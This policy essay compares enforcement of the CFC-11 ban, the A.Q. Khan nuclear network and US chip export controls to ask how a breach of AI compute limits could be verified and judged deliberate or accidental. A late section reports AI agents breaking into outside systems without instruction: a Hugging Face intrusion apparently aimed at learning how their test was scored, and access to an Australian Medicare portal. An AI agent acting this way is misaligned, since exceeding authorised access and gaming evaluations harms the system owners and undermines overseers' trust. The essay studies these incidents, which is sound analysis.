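The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required countries to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. China and other developing countries had until 2010. Manufacturers had used one of these chemicals, CFC-11, to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to shrink gradually after the ban.

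Governments report their own production, and the protocol has no inspectors to check them. But CFC-11 lasts for decades in the air and spreads around the world, so scientists can work out total emissions without any government's help:

emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount in the air

As a rough illustration, the air held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s, and about 94,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total fell by about 24,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have added about 70,000 tonnes a year.

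Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 ± 5,000 more than in the previous decade, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, and in the simulations this happened only when emissions rose. Air samples from Hawaii showed that CFC-11 had begun to arrive with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Montzka and his colleagues thought it unlikely that old foam had suddenly started leaking so much faster, and inferred that somebody was making the gas again.

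In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measuring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. They then simulated the plumes' paths using weather data, as they explained on the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This was about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from countries too far from any station.

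### What the factories revealed

The measurements could not show who was making the gas or whether officials knew. Journalists and campaigners found out more by talking to factory owners. *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, gave evidence that eighteen companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, which their executives described as common practice. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* quoted Zhang Wenbo, a refrigerator maker in Shandong, who said he had chosen the cheaper chemical to survive and that "nobody came to check".

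Some local officials had known for years. The newspaper found a 2016 report by a Shandong environment office that described "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11. Officials said in 2015 that the province had closed fifteen illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical since 2013. Other officials apparently helped the offenders. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* reports that one company told EIA its contacts in the local environment administration warned it of inspections.

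National policy had also made the banned gas more attractive. Beijing wanted better-insulated buildings, which increased demand for foam, but it was also reducing supplies of the main legal alternative to CFC-11. The price of that alternative rose, and some foam makers bought CFC-11 on the black market.

After the scandal broke, Beijing ordered inspections across the country. The journalist Chris Buckley (2018) reported that inspectors checked 1,172 businesses and found CFC-11 at only ten. Police also broke up an illegal plant in Henan province that held about 30 tonnes. These finds were tiny compared with the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes that EIA estimated illegal factories were making each year. (Production exceeds emissions because much of the gas stays in the foam for years.) Even Chen Liang, an official at China's environment ministry, told Buckley that small illegal producers could not account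 for such a volume.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, which brought global emissions back to about their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. The paper gives enforcement in China and elsewhere as the probable cause, and rules out the pandemic because emissions fell before it began.

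China may have started to act before foreign scientists exposed the problem. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that illegal production was already shrinking in 2017 or 2018. Zhang, the refrigerator maker, said officials first told him about the damage in 2017.

### Why other governments blamed weak enforcement

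The parties to the Montreal Protocol responded unanimously in July 2018, according to EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018). Their formal decision that November expressed serious concern about the emissions but did not name China. Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* described an effort to count the "rogue businesses" involved.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence. The savings went to small manufacturers and their suppliers, and the Chinese state had no obvious use for cheaper foam. Beijing also responded to the accusations with inspections, and other countries could later measure the fall in emissions. The parties also had a practical reason to be lenient, because they needed China's help to stop the production.

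On the four-grade scale, the central government looks negligent, and some local officials tolerated the breach. China could still be legally responsible. Under the protocol, each party "shall ensure" that its production stays within a numerical ceiling. The seabed chamber read "ensure" in its own treaty as a duty of effort, but a ceiling on a country's total output looks more like a duty to achieve a result.

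Nobody publicly identified plants large enough to have made most of the gas. Large producers may have closed before inspectors arrived, or officials may have protected them. Production would have stopped either way, so the fall in emissions doesn't show which happened. Nobody found the source of the rest of the global increase either. There are also signs of continuing leaks or misuse of related chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still emitted 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Factories may legally use that chemical as a raw material, so these emissions don't prove that anyone was making CFC-11.

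### From a Dutch laboratory to a nuclear market

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the form of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. Khan had access to secret designs, and in 1974 he helped translate documents about a new German centrifuge.

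India tested a nuclear device that May. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help, and left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with copies of centrifuge designs. He also knew which European companies made the parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, considered this knowledge more important than the technical details. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly delivered to him.

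Pakistan put Khan in charge of a laboratory that enriched uranium for its bomb. His foreign suppliers later became the basis of a business that sold the same technology to others:

- **Iran** bought centrifuge designs and parts from 1987.
- **North Korea** received centrifuges and related equipment, probably in the 1990s.
- **Libya** ordered a plant with about 10,000 centrifuges and also obtained the design of a bomb.

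The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* explains that Khan's network offered parts, technical advice and customer support together. Earlier buyers had to collect components from separate middlemen. The network had a base in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia and engineers in Europe, so some of what it sold never passed through Pakistan.

American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network by 2003. That October they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and told investigators where it had bought the equipment. These disclosures forced Pakistan to hold a two-month inquiry, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The association adds that Khan had apparently urged his Iranian customers to destroy some facilities and tell inspectors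 that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. He took full responsibility and said there had been no "authorization for these activities by the government". He had agreed to speak in return for assurances that Pakistan would not prosecute him, according to PBS (2004). President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but a foreign ministry spokesman said this was "not a blanket pardon" (The Washington Times, 2004). Khan then spent five years under house arrest. In 2008 he said his confession had been false, according to Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*.

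### Did Khan act alone?

Pakistan's account has some plausibility. The country built its bomb in secret, and its governments let Khan spend money and deal with foreign suppliers with very little supervision. This gave him ample opportunity to sell nuclear technology for his own profit, and he became rich. The sales to Libya, which used parts from Malaysia and middlemen in Dubai, look much like a private business.

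The trade with North Korea is harder to explain that way. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that some experts suspected the state had made a strategic decision to trade. Pakistan's Ghauri missile was nearly identical to North Korea's Nodong, so the army may have received missiles in return for centrifuges. The military also tightly controlled Khan's laboratory, so it is hard to believe that no officer noticed equipment leaving the country.

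Musharraf said he first learned of the sales from the United States in 2003. Husain Haqqani, later Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, called that explanation "incredible", according to The Washington Times (2010). Musharraf had removed Khan as head of the laboratory in 2001, so he probably suspected something by then. In a 2003 letter to his wife, described in the same article, Khan wrote that the military knew all about his deals. But he was expecting to be arrested and had a strong motive to share the blame. His confession is no better as evidence, since he made it in exchange for his freedom.

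Investigators might have resolved some of this by questioning Khan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, wanted to be sure the network could not revive. Musharraf refused to give it documents or let the UN supervise the weapons programme. His foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, promised to share information but refused to let the IAEA take part in the inquiry. The United States could not question Khan either, according to a commentary in The Washington Times (2006).

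Pakistan had an innocent reason to refuse, because Khan knew the secrets of an arsenal it still relied on. He also knew which generals and ministers, if any, had helped him. Pakistan could have refused for either reason, so the refusal does not prove that the state was guilty. But it meant that nobody outside could check the inquiry behind Pakistan's claim, which was run by a government with a direct interest in the result.

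In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts so that inspectors could compare uranium traces on them with the enriched uranium found on equipment in Iran. The results supported Iran's statement that most of the contamination had arrived with the imported parts. The tests could show where the equipment came from, but not who had approved its sale.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, the White House raised no public questions about how far Pakistan's government or army had been involved. Washington needed Musharraf's help in the war in Afghanistan, so its silence is weak evidence that it believed him.

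Most plausibly, some officers knew of the North Korean trade or approved it, while Khan ran other deals largely for profit. The claim that he acted alone would have been a poor legal defence for Pakistan, because he ran a state laboratory and what he did in that role would count as Pakistan's act even if he had exceeded his orders. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not clear which obligation it had broken. In late April 2004, almost three months after the pardon, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which closed part of that gap. Pakistan passed an export control law that September with penalties of up to 14 years in prison, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

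### Where an AI breach would fit

The table compares the two cases with a forbidden training run by a private company.

| | CFC-11 | Khan network | Forbidden training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability from outside | Good for the total, poor for a single factory | Poor until intelligence agencies and a customer exposed it | Outsiders may see a large data centre, but not what it computes |
| Who gained | Foam makers and chemical suppliers | Khan and his partners, and perhaps the army | The company, and the state if it uses the model |
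| Government's response | Inspections and closures, followed by a measurable fall | Confession, pardon, house arrest and a new law | Could include a raid and deletion of the weights, but outsiders could not confirm that no copy remained |
| Access for investigators | Campaigners and journalists could talk to factory owners | None to Khan; some equipment and information | Whatever the agreement provides |
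| Reversibility | Emissions fell within a few years, but extra gas remains in foam | Libya gave up its equipment; Iran and North Korea kept their knowledge | Good before anyone copies the weights, poor afterwards |

An AI breach would resemble the CFC-11 case because private companies own most of the equipment and can profit from breaking the rule. Scientists in Korea and Japan could measure the pollution from China without Beijing's permission. But a training run releases no such gas, so a foreign government would need spies, inspectors or a provider's records to learn that a model had passed 10^24 FLOP.

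Even atmospheric measurements would not have exposed a lone offender. One Chinese plant that officials closed in 2012 had made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in eleven months. Even if all of it had escaped at once, the amount would have been well within the global estimate's uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes a year. The breach became detectable because many factories took part for years, and scientists published the first clear evidence about five years after emissions began to rise. By contrast, one company with 1,000 rented chips could exceed the AI training cap in a month.

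The Khan case is the better guide to how governments would judge a breach of AI limits. A forbidden model would be useful to an army, as centrifuges and missiles are and cheap insulation is not, so other governments could not conclude from a company's profits that its own government had gained nothing. The Khan case is also the better guide to whether a breach can be undone once someone has copied the weights. Investigators found electronic copies of a bomb design on computers belonging to Swiss members of Khan's network, and they could not be sure that no other copies existed.

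China's denials mattered less than Pakistan's because the world could check what happened next. The equivalent after an AI breach would be to let inspectors examine the chips' records and question the engineers and officials involved. If the company had defence contracts, its government would have the same excuse as Pakistan for keeping inspectors out. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on access to people and records before any breach, and on how to protect real military secrets during the interviews.

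## Whether a rival can tell an involuntary breach from a deliberate one

Suppose China learns that an American company has trained a model with three times the permitted compute, and the US government had already agreed to let inspectors see the chips and their records. China would want to know whether the run broke the limit, who carried it out, and what American officials knew or wanted. Each question needs different evidence. Inspectors might establish within a week that the company trained the model, but China would still have to guess whether any American official had encouraged it.

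### What verification can reveal

Whether a breach occurred depends first on what the parties promised. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi's November understanding on human control of military AI appears in no written statement, so nobody could say exactly what would violate it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is much clearer, because inspectors only have to measure the run's compute.

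*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates methods a state can use alone, such as satellite images and espionage, from those that need the inspected state's cooperation. A state working alone can see the broad outline of another country's AI activity, including investment in chips and power, but can't reliably find out what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious work.

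*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check that a data centre has not hosted a large training run. The operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors re-run a sample of them in a data centre that both governments trust, compare the results with the register, and add up the unexplained chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 at the speed assumed earlier. If inspectors can confirm 100,000 chip-hours of other work, the remaining 620,000 are too few for the run. Inspectors would have to repeat the calculation over longer periods, since a customer could spread the training over two months.

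Such accounts would tie a forbidden run to a building and, through the rental contract, to a customer. If the customer is a front company, inspectors also need bank records and ownership registers to find out who was behind it.

Both reports are mainly about catching states. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that well-resourced states are trying to defeat the inspectors. They leave domestic regulation and less capable violators to later work. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification by the properties of AI systems, such as how developers trained them and what they can do. A scheme that can catch a determined state should catch most companies too, since they have fewer ways to hide. But inspectors whose only task is to detect forbidden runs can stop once they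 find one. If negotiators wanted to treat involuntary breaches differently, they would also have to task inspectors with finding out whether a breach was deliberate.

Of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe, three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. None of these can record a conversation between a minister and a chief executive. The other three rely on people:

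- **Whistleblowers** can report an order, but only if someone who knows of it is willing to betray the others. A small and loyal group is fairly safe.
- **Interviewers** can question engineers separately and compare their accounts. Their success depends on how well the accomplices lie.
- **Intelligence agencies** can intercept messages, although a government that has done so may be unable to convince anyone else without revealing its source.

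These methods are better at exposing a guilty government than at clearing an innocent one. A single email can prove that a minister knew of the run, but inspectors could interview a hundred people without proving that no minister knew.

### Revising a suspicion

A government that can't get proof has to judge probabilities. Bayes' rule tells it how far a new piece of evidence should change its mind:

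odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the government cheats ÷ chance of it if the government is sincere)

As an invented example, China starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the American government would cheat by breaking the limit through a company. Then an apparently private breach comes to light. The chance of such a breach is 60 percent if the government is a cheat and 30 percent if it is sincere, since a sincere government can also lose control of a company. The breach is twice as likely under a cheating government, so the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

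China now waits to see how the government responds. A sincere government prosecutes the company and opens the site to inspectors 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a cheating one. The table shows what happens at each step for 1,000 imaginary governments.

| Group | Cheating | Sincere | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those with an apparently private breach | 120 | 240 | 33% |
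| Those that then prosecute and open the site | 12 | 192 | 6% |
| Those that do not | 108 | 48 | 69% |
| Prosecute and open the site, if cheats imitate this 60 percent of the time | 72 | 192 | 27% |
| Do not, if cheats imitate this 60 percent of the time | 48 | 48 | 50% |

The same prosecution and openness to inspection reduce China's suspicion to 6 percent in one case but only to 27 percent in the other, because in the second case cheating governments have learned to respond the same way. A response is therefore informative only to the extent that a cheating government would find it hard to fake.

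In the original case, 48 of the 156 governments that fail to respond are sincere. They may lack the legal power to prosecute, or fear exposing military secrets at the site. If China treated every silent government as a cheat, it would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

The rival's conclusion depends heavily on its initial suspicion. If China had begun at 50 percent, the breach would have raised its estimate to 67 percent, and the full response would have lowered it only to 20 percent. Two governments could therefore watch the same trial and reasonably disagree about what it proved. Repeated breaches also increase suspicion. If China began at 20 percent, one breach would raise its estimate to 33 percent, a second similar breach to 50 percent and a third to 67 percent, assuming the breaches are independent. China would then think a sincere government with three careless companies was more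 likely guilty than not.

### Which responses are costly to fake

The economist Michael Spence gave this idea its standard form in 1973. He explained that employers could use education to pick out able workers even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that able workers found it easier to complete. The difference in cost is essential. A response that costs a sincere government and a cheat exactly the same amount does not help a rival distinguish them, however expensive it is. If being believed is worth B to either government, the response separates them when

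cost to a sincere government < B < cost to a cheat

A cheat's extra cost is usually the risk of exposure or the loss of the model it wanted.

A government that discloses a breach before anyone abroad has found it gives up the secrecy a cheat would normally want. But a cheat that expects to be caught can easily do the same by announcing the breach a few days before inspectors do. A rival would therefore want to see dated internal messages showing when officials first learned of the breach. Those messages would also reveal how well the government monitors its companies, and perhaps which security holes are still open.

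**Prosecution.** The main danger of a prosecution for a government that is cheating is that the defendant will expose it. A director who faces ten years in prison has a strong reason to name the official who encouraged him. The government can reduce that danger with a closed trial, a token sentence or a promised pardon, such as the one Khan received in Pakistan. A prosecution is more convincing if the trial is public and the defendant may call officials as witnesses. Prosecutors then have to explain how they discovered the run, and the company's training methods may come out in court. An acquittal is poor evidence of bad faith in a country with independent courts, where the government can lose even a case it wants to win, as Washington partly did against Linwei Ding.

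A government that ordered a breach can hide its role from inspectors by wiping records before they arrive, coaching staff, or showing them the data centre but not the ministry. This is harder if inspectors arrive within days, choose whom to interview, and compare the operator's register with power bills and customers' payments. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. But refusal can be innocent, as it might have been in Pakistan. A state may want to protect trade secrets and customers' data held in a data centre, as well as any military work.

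The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Such tools can protect code and weights while inspectors check a computation. They are of little use in an interview about what a minister said, because the words inspectors need as evidence may themselves be secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. Under its rules for short-notice inspections, a host may cover sensitive equipment but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the equipment is unrelated to any breach. No member requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the rule has had little testing.

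Deleting the model's weights in front of inspectors proves little, because a cheating government can keep a copy. Inspectors would learn more by testing the model first, which could show what the company had built. A model that excelled at reading naval radar, for example, would suggest a military customer rather than an insurer. Scher and Thiergart describe protected computing environments that run only code both sides have approved, without giving either side the other's sensitive data. However, the rival would also learn from the test results which tasks the model was good at and perhaps how to build another. Surrendering the chips is harder to fake than deleting the weights, because inspectors can count chips. Any government that surrendered them would lose expensive hardware, and a cheating one would also lose the means to do its next training run.

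The size of a training run helps a rival judge whether a government knew about it. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which governments choose to send, from indices, which are facts they cannot easily manipulate. Size is closer to an index. A run of 10^26 FLOP completed in a month would need about 100,000 H100s and 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A capable government could hardly claim that it had failed to notice. It could plausibly miss a run on 1,000 chips, so a government that wanted to cheat would keep the run small or divide it among several companies. A large run therefore counts heavily against a government, but a small one does little to clear it. To argue about scale in public, the accuser may have to reveal what its satellites can see, and the accused may have to open its records of chips and electricity.

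If a firm trains a forbidden model and its country's army is using it six months later, officials at least tolerated the breach after the fact. A government that breached the limit deliberately could hide this by distilling the model into a second one whose own training stayed below the cap, and giving the army the second model. Checking would mean examining classified military systems, which few governments would allow. A rival would also have to distinguish use from study, since a sincere government might ask its defence laboratories to test a seized model to guard against it.

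Interviews with staff who were free to talk, and good intelligence on who used the model, would probably be the most informative. Prosecution and deletion are easier to stage. A rival should also be careful when combining these signals, because the same ministers decide on disclosure, prosecution and deletion, and a cheating state that stages one may well stage the others. Suppose each of the three halves the odds of cheating. If they are independent, together they reduce a 33 percent suspicion to 6 percent. In the extreme case, where they always occur together, the three are no more informative than one, and the suspicion falls only to 20 percent.

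### When even the company did not intend the act

These tests assume that somebody decided to break the rule. In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems although nobody at their developer had told them to. No AI limit was in force at the time, but the incidents show that intent can be unclear even inside a company.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* says the agents went rogue in the sense that they did something their human supervisors did not want.

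The Australian case took much longer to surface. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time.

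| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
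| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company's procedures had not been good enough, and that the responsible Australian minister conceded that staff checked the inbox only once a day.

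Nearly three months of silence would look like concealment to an outsider. Part of it may not have been, because OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days. It attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. The breached agency also had reasons for discretion, and on 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

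OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". An attacker would say the same, but several facts support the company's account. The portal held little worth stealing, the agent had an ordinary research task, and OpenAI itself reported the breach, which Australia had not noticed. The agent also left a record, which a human spy rarely does, because developers can log the instructions an agent receives and the steps it takes. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how their test was scored. Such logs are unusually direct evidence of purpose, but the developer holds them and could edit them, and handing them over would expose how the model works.

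Australia set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. It treated the breach as a matter for OpenAI rather than an attack by the US government, which is understandable between allies. If Australia had put the chance of hostile American intent at 1 percent beforehand, evidence twice as likely under hostile intent would have raised it only to about 2 percent. A Chinese ministry that began at 50 percent would have reached 67 percent on the same evidence. If a company is known to have repeated accidents, an intelligence service could also hide a real operation among them.

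Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times).

### What an incident channel could settle

Collecting the evidence needed to answer LaRoche may take weeks, which a government under attack might not have. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, warned that the victim might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. No trial or inspection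 could help in that time, so the victim would have to rely on its earlier suspicion, what it could see in its own systems and what the other government told it.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September is meant for moments when one side cannot tell whether the other's breach was deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* says the system under discussion before the summit could carry warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world, and notices that an autonomous system had done something the other side might mistake for an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a separate military hotline. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* says officials could use that hotline to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The article adds that experts question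 how well the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis.

A channel between the two governments could settle some practical matters quickly. The victim could find out whether the other government admitted that the agents came from its territory, whether the activity was continuing and who could shut it down. That government could also supply times, network addresses and account names for the victim to compare with its own logs. A match would show that it had found the real source, but not that nobody had ordered the attack, since a government that had ordered it would have the same logs.

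The channel also could not carry facts that a company had not yet reported to its government. Its usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, which exchange notices around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that those notices concern the states' own actions, so the sender already knows the facts. But some of the year's AI intrusions became known only because companies reported themselves. Reports can also move slowly within a government. After OpenAI's email arrived, Australia took five days to inform its signals agency and nine to inform the prime minister's office.

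A cheat can easily claim that "no official ordered this", so the claim alone should hardly change the recipient's mind. It becomes more useful if the sender has to support it with evidence. The two governments could agree that a first message must name the company and the official who learned of the incident first, and that the agent's instructions and logs must follow within, say, 72 hours. A cheat would then have to invent a detailed story at once, before it knew what the victim's records or a later whistleblower might contradict.

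## How well states have enforced chip export controls on their own firms

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a measurement of how well a government can prevent breaches by its own firms. The United States is rich, has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips out of China, and can concentrate on one company, Nvidia, which has 80 to 95 percent of the market. Chips have serial numbers, so they should also be easier to police than model weights or research.

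### How restricted chips reach China

The United States bans the sale of A100, H100 and Blackwell chips to China and reviews sales of others, including the H200, case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Officials have approved the sale of about 880,000 of these less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Chinese buyers also get smuggled chips, which that figure does not include.

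Smugglers usually buy through a third country. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, describe a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and rented space in a local data centre so that Nvidia's inspectors would find the servers there. Some weeks later the servers went to China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases.

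American law gives sellers little reason to look closely at their sales. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS, the export control agency, can fine a company without proving that the company knew of a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that the agency has been reluctant to do so.

### How many chips got through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the estimated number of Chinese sellers (38 to 150) by the estimated number of chips each sold per month (17 to 1,000), then combined this with a second estimate for cloud companies that serve as fronts. Their result for 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would exceed 12,500 chips that year.

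Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- **Diversion:** it added up the chips that indictments and journalists say went missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The median was 530,000.
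- **Resale:** it estimated the number of sellers inside China and how much each sold, as CNAS had done. The median was 700,000.

The two results are close, but they partly depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion has been discovered. Two unproven cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in its list of allegations. An estimate for ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100 equivalents, but it built on the CNAS figure, so it adds little independent support.

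Customs records provide a better check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

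Direct records document far less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched trade records and found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes within about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so the true number is almost certainly higher. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the total could be half or double Epoch AI's central figure.

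### Prosecutions

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that in the indictment, prosecutors state only that $510 million worth arrived there. In Texas, investigators broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. One firm in that investigation, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025, and its plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that officials believe reached China. Other cases involve 400 A100s and about 1,600 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation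 into Singapore company* reports the arrest of a Californian man over more than $300 million worth of chips. He faces up to 20 years in prison.

American authorities can punish smugglers they can reach. But Hao Global's guilty plea covers less than 1 percent of the chips that Epoch AI counts as allegedly diverted, and prosecutors have not yet proved the charges in the biggest cases.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

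Megaspeed International, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 chips. According to a press investigation that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but no court has examined the matter.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over. The joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement also did not specify which rules Megaspeed may have broken.

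The New York Times alleged that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments. The New York Times also reported that the department had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators, citing a senior official's consent. The department denies that the official interfered, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

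The United States has punished some firms for breaching its chip export controls, but large numbers of restricted chips still appear to reach China. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip design tools to a Chinese military university. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, years before the penalty. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

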